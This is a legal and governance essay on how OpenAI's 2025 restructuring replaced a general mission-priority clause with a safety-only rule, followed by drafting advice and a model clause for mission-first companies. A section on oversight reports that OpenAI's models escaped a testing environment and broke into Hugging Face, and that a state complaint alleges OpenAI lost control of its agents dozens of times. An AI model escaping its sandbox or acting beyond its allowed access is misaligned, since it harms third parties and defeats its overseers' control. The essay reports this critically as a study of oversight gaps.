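By the time those nonprofits sued, OpenAI no longer had a general mission-priority clause. On 28 October 2025 it completed a restructuring that replaced its main LLC with a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must put the mission first only on safety and security issues. The old clause ended because the people who could change the contract chose to do so, and no court ever ruled on it.

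### Amendment, merger and conversion

The simplest way to remove a clause is to amend the agreement. Under the Delaware Code, the members of an LLC must follow any amendment procedure in their operating agreement. If there is none, they must all agree to the change. Many agreements let the manager make most changes alone or with majority support.

Members can also end a clause without amending it, by merging or converting the LLC. If the LLC merges into another company, its operating agreement ends. If it converts, it keeps its property, contracts and debts but takes another legal form. When that form is a corporation, a certificate of incorporation and bylaws replace the operating agreement, and the old promises survive only if someone writes them into the new documents. Unless the operating agreement sets a different rule, members entitled to more than half of the profits can approve either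 step.

Suppose the water charity's operating agreement requires every member's consent to amend the clause that puts villages first, but does not mention conversion. The charity owns 60 percent of the profits, so it could convert the company by itself and drop the clause. If the investors owned that share instead, they could in principle do the same against the charity's wishes.

Much depends on the exact wording. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court let preferred stockholders vote on a merger that would wipe out their rights under the company's charter. They won because the charter gave them a vote on harmful changes made "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

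### Who had to agree at OpenAI

OpenAI has published little about whose consent it needed, though it says the nonprofit's board approved the terms unanimously. The published pages of the Aestas agreement cover transfers of interests, not amendments or conversions, and almost none of OpenAI Global's terms are public. The nonprofit's power came mainly from owning the manager. As a member, it would have had little say unless the agreements departed from the default vote, because its ordinary stake was only about 2 percent, according to 2023 reporting cited in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

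Microsoft presumably had to agree, since one of its executives testified that it held effective approval rights over major transactions. Its rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI, but Not For Private Gain reported that the restructuring ended that exclusion. It is not public whether the other investors and the employees voted. OpenAI GP LLC had signed the 2023 Aestas agreement on the members' behalf and may have signed for them again.

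The attorneys general of California and Delaware had no vote under the contract. But they could have sued to stop the nonprofit from taking part, and even a weak lawsuit might have lasted past the end of 2025, when OpenAI risked having to return $20 billion to investors. That gave both officials a strong position in negotiations.

Most of the parties with a say in the change stood to gain from it. Investors and employees exchanged interests with capped returns for ordinary stock with no cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to profits above the caps. It received 26 percent of the public benefit corporation, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a warrant that will bring it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The old clause was meant to benefit humanity, but the public had no vote on replacing it and depended on the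 nonprofit's directors and two elected officials to protect its interests.

### What the directors of a PBC owe by default

Under section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, the directors of a PBC must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. None automatically takes priority. The law treats directors as having met this duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could have approved it. Directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because the public has an interest in the benefit.

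In practice this allows directors to favour the mission but rarely requires them to. In the earlier example, where a six-month delay would cost investors $400 million, directors of a PBC could delay the release or go ahead with it, provided they had studied the safety team's warning and had no personal stake in the outcome. This protects the mission better than an ordinary corporation does, since directors there would be in legal trouble if they openly gave up $400 million for humanity, but much less than a clause that requires the mission to come first.

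Under section 367, plaintiffs suing over the balance must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. If 26 percent of OpenAI's PBC was worth $130 billion, 2 percent was worth $10 billion. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Customers, neighbours and charities without stock cannot sue over the balance.

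### The critics' case and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's first plan, announced in December 2024, would have ended the mission's priority and the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable projects in areas such as health care and education. On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene. They warned that a corporate board "with no accountability for the public interest" would make every important decision.

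On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Not For Private Gain replied a week later that control of a public benefit corporation (PBC) was no substitute for a general rule putting the mission first, because any directors the nonprofit appointed would have to balance the mission against shareholders' returns.

OpenAI answered the April petition on 15 May with a 13-page letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). OpenAI's lawyers cited the old clause as evidence of good faith, writing that investors had been told the mission took precedence and had put in their money "with profit always subordinated to the social mission". Two pages later, they explained that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against two other interests, but they did not acknowledge that this was a weaker commitment.

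The lawyers relied instead on the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them "at any time, for any reason", and would have to consent to any change in the mission or sale of the company. The lawyers dismissed the petitioners' claim that this was a "conversion" to a for-profit entity, arguing that a for-profit company under the nonprofit was only changing its legal form.

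They also argued that the mission needed the money. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because it could not offer ordinary equity, and those who did invest had done so on the condition that it adopt a new structure. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion. They argued that if OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable mission might control AGI.

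A charity should take that argument seriously, because a mission-priority clause is worth little in a company that can no longer compete. But as OpenAI described it, investors objected that they could not get "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", which is a complaint about capped returns and unfamiliar units. OpenAI could have given them ordinary stock and still written the mission's priority into the PBC's certificate, as Not For Private Gain had requested. The letter contains no evidence that investors would have refused those terms.

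### The conditions of October 2025

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had both been reviewing the plans for at least a year. Delaware's Kathleen Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to advise on whether the nonprofit was getting a fair deal (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). On 27 October 2025, California's office signed a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit, agreeing not to object to the restructuring on certain conditions (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). Jennings issued a similar statement the next day.

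Under the California memorandum, the PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit and must publish OpenAI's Charter as the principles it will follow. On safety and security decisions, its directors may consider only the mission and are expressly barred from considering stockholders' financial interests. This rule is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

The nonprofit holds Class N stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and a power to remove them. While it holds that stock, the PBC needs its written approval to amend the article that states the mission, sell the company or material assets, or create other shares that can vote on directors. Other stockholders can remove directors too. Not For Private Gain found that a two-thirds vote is enough, although the other stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If all shares count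 equally in that vote, the stockholders other than the nonprofit, who held 74 percent at closing, would have to be almost unanimous to reach two-thirds without it. The nonprofit would then choose the new directors.

The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board oversees how the whole group develops and releases its models. It can order safety measures, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A separate contract between the nonprofit and the PBC is supposed to give the committee the right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but may attend its meetings.

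The memorandum gives California several ways to check compliance. The PBC must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet state officials every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the PBC's mission or control. This gives the state time to go to court, but not a veto. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither party can end the agreement alone.

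| | Mission-priority clause, to October 2025 | Mission-only rule, since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any conflict between the mission and profit | Safety and security issues. Directors balance interests on everything else |
| Who is bound | "The Company" in the 2023 notices, and arguably its manager | The PBC's directors and the nonprofit's safety committee |
| Who can enforce it | The nonprofit through the manager, members with standing, and attorneys general indirectly | The nonprofit through its committee and its power over directors, attorneys general under their agreements, and possibly stockholders |
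| Who can amend it | Not public | The PBC's board and stockholders. The nonprofit must approve changes to the mission article |

### What OpenAI gained in precision and lost in scope

For safety decisions, the new rule is better drafted than the old clause. It explicitly binds the directors, which removes the doubt about whether a duty on "the Company" also bound its manager. It also forbids them to consider something specific, which makes a breach easier to prove. The certificate is public, whereas Section 6.4 of the old agreements is still unpublished.

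The Foundation is itself a stockholder, so the rule also bars the directors from releasing a risky model just to raise the value of the Foundation's shares. The rule makes it harder, though not impossible, for a director to argue that revenue serves the mission by paying for research.

The mission now takes priority over investor returns only on questions of safety. Suppose the filter company became a PBC with a similar rule. If a laboratory found that its filters were leaching lead into the water, the directors would have to ignore the cost of a recall. But if they were considering tripling the price, which the poorest villages couldn't afford, they could weigh the villages' interests against the investors' and favor the investors. A general priority clause would have required them to put the villages first in both cases.

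The change also brought back the conflict of duties that such a clause is meant to remove. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board. Their two duties match on safety, but on pricing, advertising or lobbying they must advance the mission as directors of the charity and balance it against profit as directors of the company. The California memorandum requires annual training for directors who sit on both boards, meant to teach them that they owe their duties to the mission and not to "private or other interests". That fits the old clause better than it fits section 365, which requires them to consider stockholders' interests. The Foundation's right to approve a sale of the company or its material assets covers some of the largest conflicts, but not everyday ones.

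It is less clear how well the rule is protected from amendment. The memorandum requires the Foundation's approval for changes to the article on the PBC's public benefit, but does not specify whether the mission-only rule is in that article. If it is elsewhere, the Foundation would have to rely mainly on its power to choose directors, since a Delaware corporation's board normally has to propose an amendment before stockholders can vote on it. Removing the rule would still break the agreements with the attorneys general.

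No court has tested the rule either. A stockholder might argue that a certificate cannot excuse directors from the balancing that section 365 requires. OpenAI would reply that Delaware law lets a certificate limit the board's powers and that everyone who bought stock could read the limit. It is also unclear whether stockholders need 2 percent of the shares to enforce the rule. Section 367 sets that threshold for suits over the balancing requirement, but a plaintiff could argue that the rule replaces that requirement on safety matters.

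### What counts as a safety or security issue

The definition of "safety and security" is the most important wording in the rule because the priority now depends on the subject of a decision. Under the California memorandum, the term includes everything the safety committee's members do in that role. This definition settles little because it does not establish which decisions must go to the committee.

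Stopping the release of a model that can design weapons is plainly a safety decision, but a cut to a safety team's budget, a military contract, or a campaign against a law that would require safety tests is harder to classify. Commercial pressure is strongest in such cases, and a board that preferred to consider profit could call them business decisions. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the rule did not expressly cover lobbying.

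Not For Private Gain (2026) returned to the problem that September. OpenAI had still not explained publicly how it interpreted "safety and security", so outsiders could not tell what the committee had a right to approve. It had also not published the contract that creates this right, or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. The campaigners pointed out that OpenAI could resolve the uncertainty by disclosing the relevant wording. The memorandum does entitle California's attorney general to a copy of the contract.

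Even when a decision counts as a safety issue, the mission may be a weak guide. The 2023 notices referred to ensuring that "safe" AGI is developed, whereas the current mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that it would be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. This worry seems somewhat overstated, since an AGI that caused a catastrophe would hardly benefit humanity, and the Charter that the PBC must follow has a section on long-term safety. But a board that wanted to take a risk would find it easier to defend under the shorter wording.

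### Two delayed releases and one break-in

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information, which delayed the release. He recalled no resistance from the company.

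The two delays are stronger evidence than there is for the old clause, which no one is known to have invoked to delay a product, but it is still weak. Not For Private Gain noted that the reasons and dates of the delays are not public. The committee has had its authority since September 2024, so one or both delays may have come before the restructuring. If the committee never meets resistance, the company may respect it, or the committee may ask only for delays that the company can easily accept.

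A harder test came two months later, on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face had publicly reported the attack.

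The incident exposed two gaps in the new arrangement. The mission-only rule binds directors, but employees decided to continue testing, probably without any director knowing. The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, also didn't help because the model did harm before it was released. The committee's general authority also covers development, so it could have ordered safer testing if it had known of the danger. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. Afterwards, the company had the committee oversee its investigation.

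Part-time directors can learn about such problems only if someone tells them. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although it had hired people to run its grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", even though it has the power to stop a release.

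None of this proves that the directors considered profit when they should not have. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, and the public evidence supports little more than that. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, argues more broadly that the leading AI companies all end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest", whatever their legal structure. Kolter's two delays count against so broad a claim, as does OpenAI's decision to pause some training and testing when a later model, Astra, approached the highest level of cyber risk in the company's own framework. However, neither the delays nor the pause shows how much profit OpenAI gave up.

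Without waiting for the committee, Bonta sued both the Foundation and the PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, as Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

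The state brought the case under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business, so it does not have to prove that a director considered the wrong interests or that a charity neglected its purpose. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If that is true, the state did not get the information it wanted about the incidents from the regular meetings promised in the memorandum.

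### The second director and the annual report

Two of the 2025 conditions had to be met by about late October 2026. One required OpenAI to add a second nonprofit director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. At the time of the restructuring, Kolter was the only one. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, but put them on both boards.

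On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation named Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee. He is only a non-voting observer at the PBC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

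Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition that at least two of the nonprofit's directors not serve on the PBC's board. California's memorandum differed slightly, and called for at least one "current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read strictly, that means someone who was already a director in October 2025, which Christiano was not. In early November 2026, OpenAI's page on its structure still said that a second director "will" move to the Foundation's board alone. The difference in wording probably matters little in practice, since the condition was meant to secure a second independent voice and Christiano is one. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard published a year after the deal, accepts that he satisfies the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

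The other condition was the PBC's first public report on its progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain had found no such report by September 2026, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. The memorandum requires reports "at least annually" but gives no date, so OpenAI might argue that it has until the end of the calendar year. The delay matters because the report is the only regular account of the mission that the public, and not just state officials, has a right to see. The campaigners had asked OpenAI to use the report to define "safety and security" and to explain what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack.

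### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026, days before news broke that 42 state attorneys general were investigating it over matters including user safety, according to Stan (2026) in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. The listing could come in 2027, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*.

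If OpenAI's stock were listed on a national exchange, shareholders would need a far smaller holding to sue over how the directors balance competing interests. At the spring 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the required 2 percent holding is worth about $17 billion, so only a handful of investors could sue without pooling their shares. After a listing, $2 million worth of stock would be enough. A foundation or a group of campaigners could afford that, although the usual rules for derivative suits would still require them to have owned stock at the time of the decision they challenged.

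Investors who want higher returns could also use the lower threshold, and there are many more of them. They could sue the directors for giving the mission too much weight in decisions outside the mission-only rule. Directors who had informed themselves and had no conflict of interest would probably win, but the threat of suits and a daily share price would add to the pressure for profit.

The Foundation's powers should survive a listing if OpenAI keeps the Class N stock as it is. Ordinary shares sold to the public would carry no vote on directors, and OpenAI would need the Foundation's written approval to create shares that did. But the Foundation's board can give up its special stock, and nine of its members also sit on the board of the company selling the shares. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will continue after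 the offering.

Bonta would not automatically get a say in a listing, because it requires 21 days' notice only if it changes control of the PBC or reduces the Foundation's rights. In May 2026 a coalition of California groups asked him to act before the offering, according to the Economic Security Project. They wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether its board was independent enough. Both requests would be easier to grant before the sale, because afterward there would be new stockholders who had bought shares on the existing terms.

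## Wording and legal forms that make the priority enforceable

California and Delaware had to bargain for OpenAI's safety rule after the company had investors with other priorities. A charity that is still forming its company can write stronger terms into the operating agreement before it accepts investment. Delaware law allows most of these terms, but each one makes the company harder to run or its ownership interests harder to sell.

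### Duties a court can apply

Writing "shall" instead of "may" removes the managers' freedom to favour profit. But managers can then be sued whether they favour profit or the mission, and investors can no longer hope that a more commercial board will one day ignore the mission.

The clause should also identify who must obey it. OpenAI's 2023 notices put the duty on "the Company", so its manager could argue that it had promised nothing. Naming each manager in the clause removes that argument, though some good candidates may then turn down the job or want more insurance.

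A charity can instead give certain decisions to a separate committee. Delaware lets an LLC's manager delegate any of its powers, and the delegation is irrevocable if it states that it is. In 2021 the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 18, Title 6 of the Delaware Code* extended this to managers with a conflict of interest, and provided that the committee does not inherit the conflict just because the manager had one. Directors who serve both a charity and its company could therefore hand decisions about product releases to people who serve only one of them. But the managers cannot easily take the power back if the committee turns out to be incompetent. Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. This would put each company at less of a disadvantage, since its competitors would face the same restriction.

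Even a clear duty leaves managers to decide whether the mission and profit conflict. A trigger, meaning a specified event that starts a required procedure, takes some of that decision away from them. The event might be the sale of a design, the release of an AI model that passes a stated danger threshold, or a price rise above a set percentage. Outsiders can usually tell whether such an event has happened, but drafters cannot foresee every important one, and managers can stay just below a threshold. If the trigger is a price rise of more than 10 percent in a year, managers can raise the price by 9 percent every year and more than double it in nine years without starting the procedure. A trigger therefore works best alongside a general duty. OpenAI's 2025 rule is triggered by safety and security decisions but does not include a general duty.

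### An enforcer with its own money

Investors seldom want to enforce a mission clause, and the charity's directors may be the people who broke it. An operating agreement can assign enforcement to an outsider. In its May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain suggested that OpenAI could write into its new company's certificate an enforcement regime at least as independent as oversight by the attorneys general, but did not describe how it would work. The enforcer could be a second charity with no stake in the company.

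The enforcer needs a budget that the managers cannot cut, because otherwise they could end a lawsuit by refusing to fund it. If the filter company paid its enforcer $100,000 a year, it would spend $1 million over ten years, a fifth of the $5 million it expects to earn from the villages. That expense would be tiny for OpenAI, but a small company might have to share an enforcer with others.

Whoever enforces the priority also needs access to the company's records. Since 2021, members of a Delaware LLC have been entitled only to information that is "necessary and essential" to their stated purpose, unless the agreement gives them more or less. An outsider has no such right under the statute, so the agreement has to grant one. The company then has to trust another organisation with its secrets. A confidentiality duty can reduce that risk but not remove it.

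The enforcer should be able to sue in its own name instead of on the company's behalf, because a manager accused of neglecting the mission may try to put a committee in charge of a derivative suit, where the claim belongs to the company. When an investor sued the general partner of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell for failing to run the business to the standards in the partnership agreement, the general partner set up a committee to take over the case. The Court of Chancery did not let the committee do so, reasoning that it shared the general partner's conflict. Ayres, Zeberkiewicz and Seraydarian (2021) explain in *Proposed Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* that the 2021 changes on delegation were meant to set a different rule, so a manager may now find it easier to hand a derivative suit to a committee. The committee would have no such power over a claim the enforcer brings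 under its own contractual right.

Delaware's attorney general has one direct power over LLCs. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 18, Title 6 of the Delaware Code* of 2018, the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to cancel an LLC's certificate of formation if the LLC abuses its powers, and the court can then wind up the company. It is uncertain whether breaking a mission clause would count as abuse. Closing the filter company would also leave the villages without filters, so an enforcer that can ask for a narrower order would be more useful.

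### Locks on amendment, and a remedy

A clause that puts the mission first doesn't help if the members can delete it. Manesh (2019) points out in *Introducing the Totally Unnecessary Benefit LLC* that an ordinary operating agreement can require every member's consent to change its public-benefit terms. This protects each member from the others, but it helps the public only if at least one member would rather keep the clause than be paid to give it up. Most of the parties with a say in OpenAI's restructuring stood to gain from it.

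An enforcer with no financial stake is a safer choice, and Delaware law allows an agreement to require the consent of someone who is not a party to it. The agreement should require the enforcer's consent for amendments, mergers, conversions and divisions (in which an LLC splits into several). It should also require consent for a sale of most of the assets, because the clause would then govern a company with little left in it. This requirement can slow urgent deals, since a company that needs a rescue within weeks would have to get the enforcer's consent first.

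Damages are rarely a suitable remedy when a company has made money by putting profit first, so the agreement should state another, such as making a forbidden transaction void. In *CompoSecure v. Cardux* (2018), the Delaware Supreme Court held that when an LLC agreement declares an unauthorised act "void and of no force or effect whatsoever", nobody can approve it afterwards.

Legislators softened that rule in 2021. The people whose approval the agreement required can now ratify a void act, and so can the people who can amend the agreement to allow it. Suppose the filter company's agreement makes a sale void without the enforcer's consent, but lets the managers amend the agreement alone. The managers could sell the design without that consent and then ratify the sale. The agreement must therefore require the enforcer's consent both to the sale and to any amendment that would remove that requirement.

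Anyone who claims that a ratification has substantially harmed them can ask the Court of Chancery to review it. But the harm does not count if the transaction would have caused it even if valid from the start, so a challenge by a village that lost its filters through the sale would probably fail. Voiding transactions also has a commercial drawback, since careful buyers and lenders will want proof of the enforcer's consent before they sign.

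### A model clause

The clause below is an illustration for the filter company. A lawyer would need to fit it to the rest of an agreement.

1. Each manager shall put safe water for poor villages ahead of the members' financial return whenever the two conflict. No manager is liable to a member for doing so.
2. Before the Company sells or exclusively licenses a filter design, stops supplying a village, or raises a price by more than 10 percent in a year, the managers shall decide in writing whether the step serves that purpose. They may consider whether the Company can stay in business, but not the members' financial return. They shall send the decision to the Enforcer at least 30 days before acting. The Enforcer may waive this paragraph in writing.
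3. The Enforcer is [a named charity that owns no interest in the Company]. It may inspect any Company record, choose its own lawyers and sue in its own name to enforce this clause. The Company shall pay it $100,000 a year, plus the reasonable cost of any suit it wins. It shall name a successor before it closes.
4. Any amendment, merger, conversion, division, dissolution or sale of most of the Company's assets needs the Enforcer's written consent if it would weaken or end this clause.
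5. A transaction that breaches paragraph 2 or 4 is void. The Enforcer may ask the Court of Chancery to order compliance. A manager who knowingly breaches this clause shall resign and repay any personal gain. No other term of this agreement excuses a breach.

| | Model clause | OpenAI's 2023 notices |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Managers "shall" put villages ahead of returns | The duty to the mission must "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" |
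| Who owes the duty | Each manager | "The Company" |
| Trigger | Three kinds of decision, alongside the general duty | None |
| Enforcer | A named charity with money and records | None |
| Changes to the clause | Enforcer must consent, including to mergers and conversions | Not mentioned |
| Remedy | Void transactions, court orders, resignation and repayment | None |
| Warning to investors | Managers are not liable for putting villages first | The company may never make a profit and may reinvest all its cash |

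Some of OpenAI's missing terms may be in the unpublished Section 6.4. OpenAI's wording is better on the last line because it made much clearer to investors what they were giving up. A charity could easily add a similar warning.

Under the model clause, managers who wanted to accept the kitchen company's $50 million offer would have to write down why an exclusive sale serves the villages. They could not rely on the investors' $20 million or the charity's $30 million, because the investors and the charity are both members. If they went ahead anyway, the enforcer would have 30 days to ask a court to stop them.

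That rule could block a sale that would help the villages more than the filters would, so paragraph 2 lets the enforcer waive it. The managers would find a waiver harder to get than their own approval, because they would have to convince an organisation that gains nothing from the sale.

### Veto shares in steward-owned companies

Some companies already give an outsider this kind of veto. In a steward-owned company, people connected to the business keep the votes, and the owners cannot sell the company for their own profit. Many of these companies issue a veto share to an independent foundation. The share usually carries about 1 percent of the votes and no role in management, but the company needs the foundation's approval to sell itself or remove its ownership rules.

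Ecosia, a Berlin-based search engine that spends its profits on planting trees, adopted this structure in 2018. Its owners, Christian Kroll and Tim Schumacher, gave up the right to sell the company for profit or to take its profits out. They also gave the Purpose Foundation a small stake with a veto, which it can use to stop later owners from restoring those rights.

A foundation with a veto can prevent a transaction that would end the mission, and it needs few staff because such transactions are rare. But it cannot make managers act. If Ecosia planted fewer trees and spent the money on offices, a veto over sales would not help. St. David's half of the hospital board had the same weakness. Kroll and Schumacher were giving up their own rights, but outside investors are harder to persuade because many expect to make their money by selling the company.

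### The low-profit limited liability company

A charity can look for a legal form that already puts mission first, rather than drafting that priority itself. The closest is the low-profit limited liability company, or L3C, which Vermont introduced in 2008. The Vermont Statutes' *Low-Profit Limited Liability Companies* sets conditions that the company must meet at all times. It must significantly further a charitable or educational purpose without which its founders would not have formed it. Producing income or increasing the value of property cannot be a significant purpose, though a large profit does not by itself prove a breach. Political or legislative aims cannot be a purpose at all.

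On paper, the L3C statute is stricter than OpenAI's clause, which ranked profit second but still allowed it to be a significant aim. The law review article *Purpose with Profit* (2011) argues that L3C managers may pursue profit to keep the company healthy, but must choose the charitable purpose when the two cannot be reconciled. The statute does not state the managers' duty in those words, so a careful founder would still write it into the operating agreement. The Maine Revised Statutes help a little by requiring the company's certificate to list its specific charitable purposes.

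The odd wording comes from the federal tax test for program-related investments. The lawyer Robert Lang designed the form to attract these investments from charitable foundations, and its drafters copied the test but replaced "investment" with "company". The whole business therefore has to pass a test meant for a single investment. Critics quoted in *Purpose with Profit* asked how a company could be "low profit" if profit could not be a significant purpose.

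The tax advantage of the low-profit limited liability company (L3C) is also doubtful. The guide *Low-profit limited liability companies* claims that the form lets foundations invest without first seeking IRS approval. Two committees of the American Bar Association's Business Law Section concluded that an L3C is no better than any other form for receiving such investments. The committees have the stronger case, because the federal test depends on the foundation's reasons for investing, which a company's legal form under state law cannot establish.

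Enforcement is weak too. Under Vermont's original law, an L3C that stopped meeting the conditions became an ordinary LLC, so the main penalty for putting profit first was losing the L3C name. *Purpose with Profit* proposes leaving enforcement to the members, arguing that attorneys general are overworked and owners have more reason to act. That works if the members invested mainly for the charitable purpose. The article discourages profit-seekers from investing because they might drain the company with lawsuits for not making enough money.

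The consulting firm interSector Partners, itself an L3C, counted 1,758 L3Cs at the end of 2019. One of them, the Paradigm Project, resembles the invented filter company. It sells stoves and water filters to poor households abroad and uses carbon credit income to keep them affordable. But states have lost interest in the form. In 2013, North Carolina became the first state to repeal its L3C law, according to *Social Responsibility or Marketing Ploy* (Cohen, 2014). A 2023 Rhode Island bill would also have dropped the form, but legislators held it for further study. In spring 2026, New York University's Grunin Center, which tracks these laws, listed eight states with the form, none of which had adopted it after 2013.

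### Delaware's public benefit LLC and limited partnership

Delaware has no L3C. It introduced a statutory public benefit LLC in 2018 and a matching limited partnership in 2019. Their managers have the same balancing duty as the directors of a public benefit corporation.

A charity that wants strict priority should probably avoid both the statutory public benefit limited partnership and the statutory public benefit LLC. Under the Delaware Code's *Statutory Public Benefit Limited Partnerships* chapter, a partnership agreement may not alter the statute's requirements, and any inconsistent term has no effect. The LLC statute contains the same rule. A manager sued under a clause that always puts the mission first could argue that the clause is invalid because it forbids the balancing that the statute requires. That argument is not available in an ordinary LLC. The partnership chapter also expressly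 allows partnerships to serve a public benefit without adopting the statutory form, and to use the name "public benefit limited partnership".

The right to sue is also narrower in a public benefit LLC than in an ordinary one. PocketLaw's *Derivative suits* reproduces the public benefit LLC provision, which copies the threshold for public benefit corporations. In an unlisted company, members must together hold at least a 2 percent share of the profits to sue over balancing. The Delaware Code's *Derivative Actions* subchapter, which covers ordinary LLCs, sets no minimum holding. Someone with 1 percent of the filter company could therefore bring a derivative suit if it were an ordinary LLC, but would need other members to join a suit over the balancing duty if it were a public benefit LLC. Kansas Legislature's *Derivative lawsuits* (2023) allows an operating agreement to set a different threshold.

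Managers who fail to balance the required interests owe no money damages unless the agreement provides for them. They must report on the public benefit at least every two years, but only to the owners. In 2021 Delaware also repealed its special voting rule for certain amendments and mergers, so founders who want to protect the mission from such changes have to write their own rule. Manesh regards the form as mostly a brand, since an ordinary LLC can already do everything it offers. B Lab, the nonprofit behind much of the benefit corporation movement, has long published free model wording for ordinary operating agreements.

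No one knows how many companies use these forms. Guan and Mazloum (2024), in *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2023–2024*, explain that most social enterprises are private and that reliable data on their legal forms do not exist. They list benefit LLC laws in Delaware, Maryland, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Utah but omit Kansas. Only Delaware has the partnership form.

Court decisions are just as scarce, so founders who choose a statutory form will have little settled law to rely on. Not For Private Gain said in May 2025 that no reported case had ever enforced a Delaware public benefit corporation's mission, more than a decade after the law passed. No well-known case enforces an L3C's purpose either, though an obscure one may exist.

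### Whether investors will accept strict priority

*Purpose with Profit* predicts that when traditional investors learn that charity comes first, "most are likely to run in the other direction". *Low-profit limited liability companies* adds that donors can also hesitate to support a business that makes a profit. A company with a strict clause may therefore struggle to attract either group.

Many investors, though, will accept the clause if the price is lower. Suppose investors would pay $10 million for 40 percent of the filter company without a priority clause. They see a 10 percent chance of an offer like the kitchen company's, which would bring them $18 million more than selling to villages. If the clause rules out accepting it, they lose $1.8 million on average. They should still be willing to pay $8.2 million for the same share, or $10 million for about 49 percent. In the second case,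 the charity would keep about 51 percent of the profits instead of 60 percent.

Foundations can make up some of the difference by accepting lower returns. If a foundation and a private investor each put $5 million into a company that earns 4 percent a year, the company has $400,000 a year to distribute. If the foundation accepts 1 percent, it takes $50,000 and leaves $350,000 for the private investor, a 7 percent return. *Purpose with Profit* describes this as one of the L3C's attractions, but warns against using cheap foundation money mainly to enrich other investors.

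Companies with priority terms have raised money from investors who wanted a profit. HCA joined the St. David's partnership under an agreement that required the manager to meet a charitable standard. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Jones writes that Microsoft agreed that the charity could pursue public benefit exclusively and would owe Microsoft none of the usual duties to enrich investors. These cases show that priority terms don't necessarily keep large investors out. They are weaker evidence about a clause like the model clause, because HCA shared control of the hospitals, OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computing power, and neither arrangement had an independent enforcer.

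Jones also gives the best reason to settle the terms early. He compares investors to a lion that lies down with a lamb until food is scarce, and argues that OpenAI gave up its structure when capital became scarce. If the only investors left insist on ending the priority, the enforcer has to either consent or let the company run out of money.
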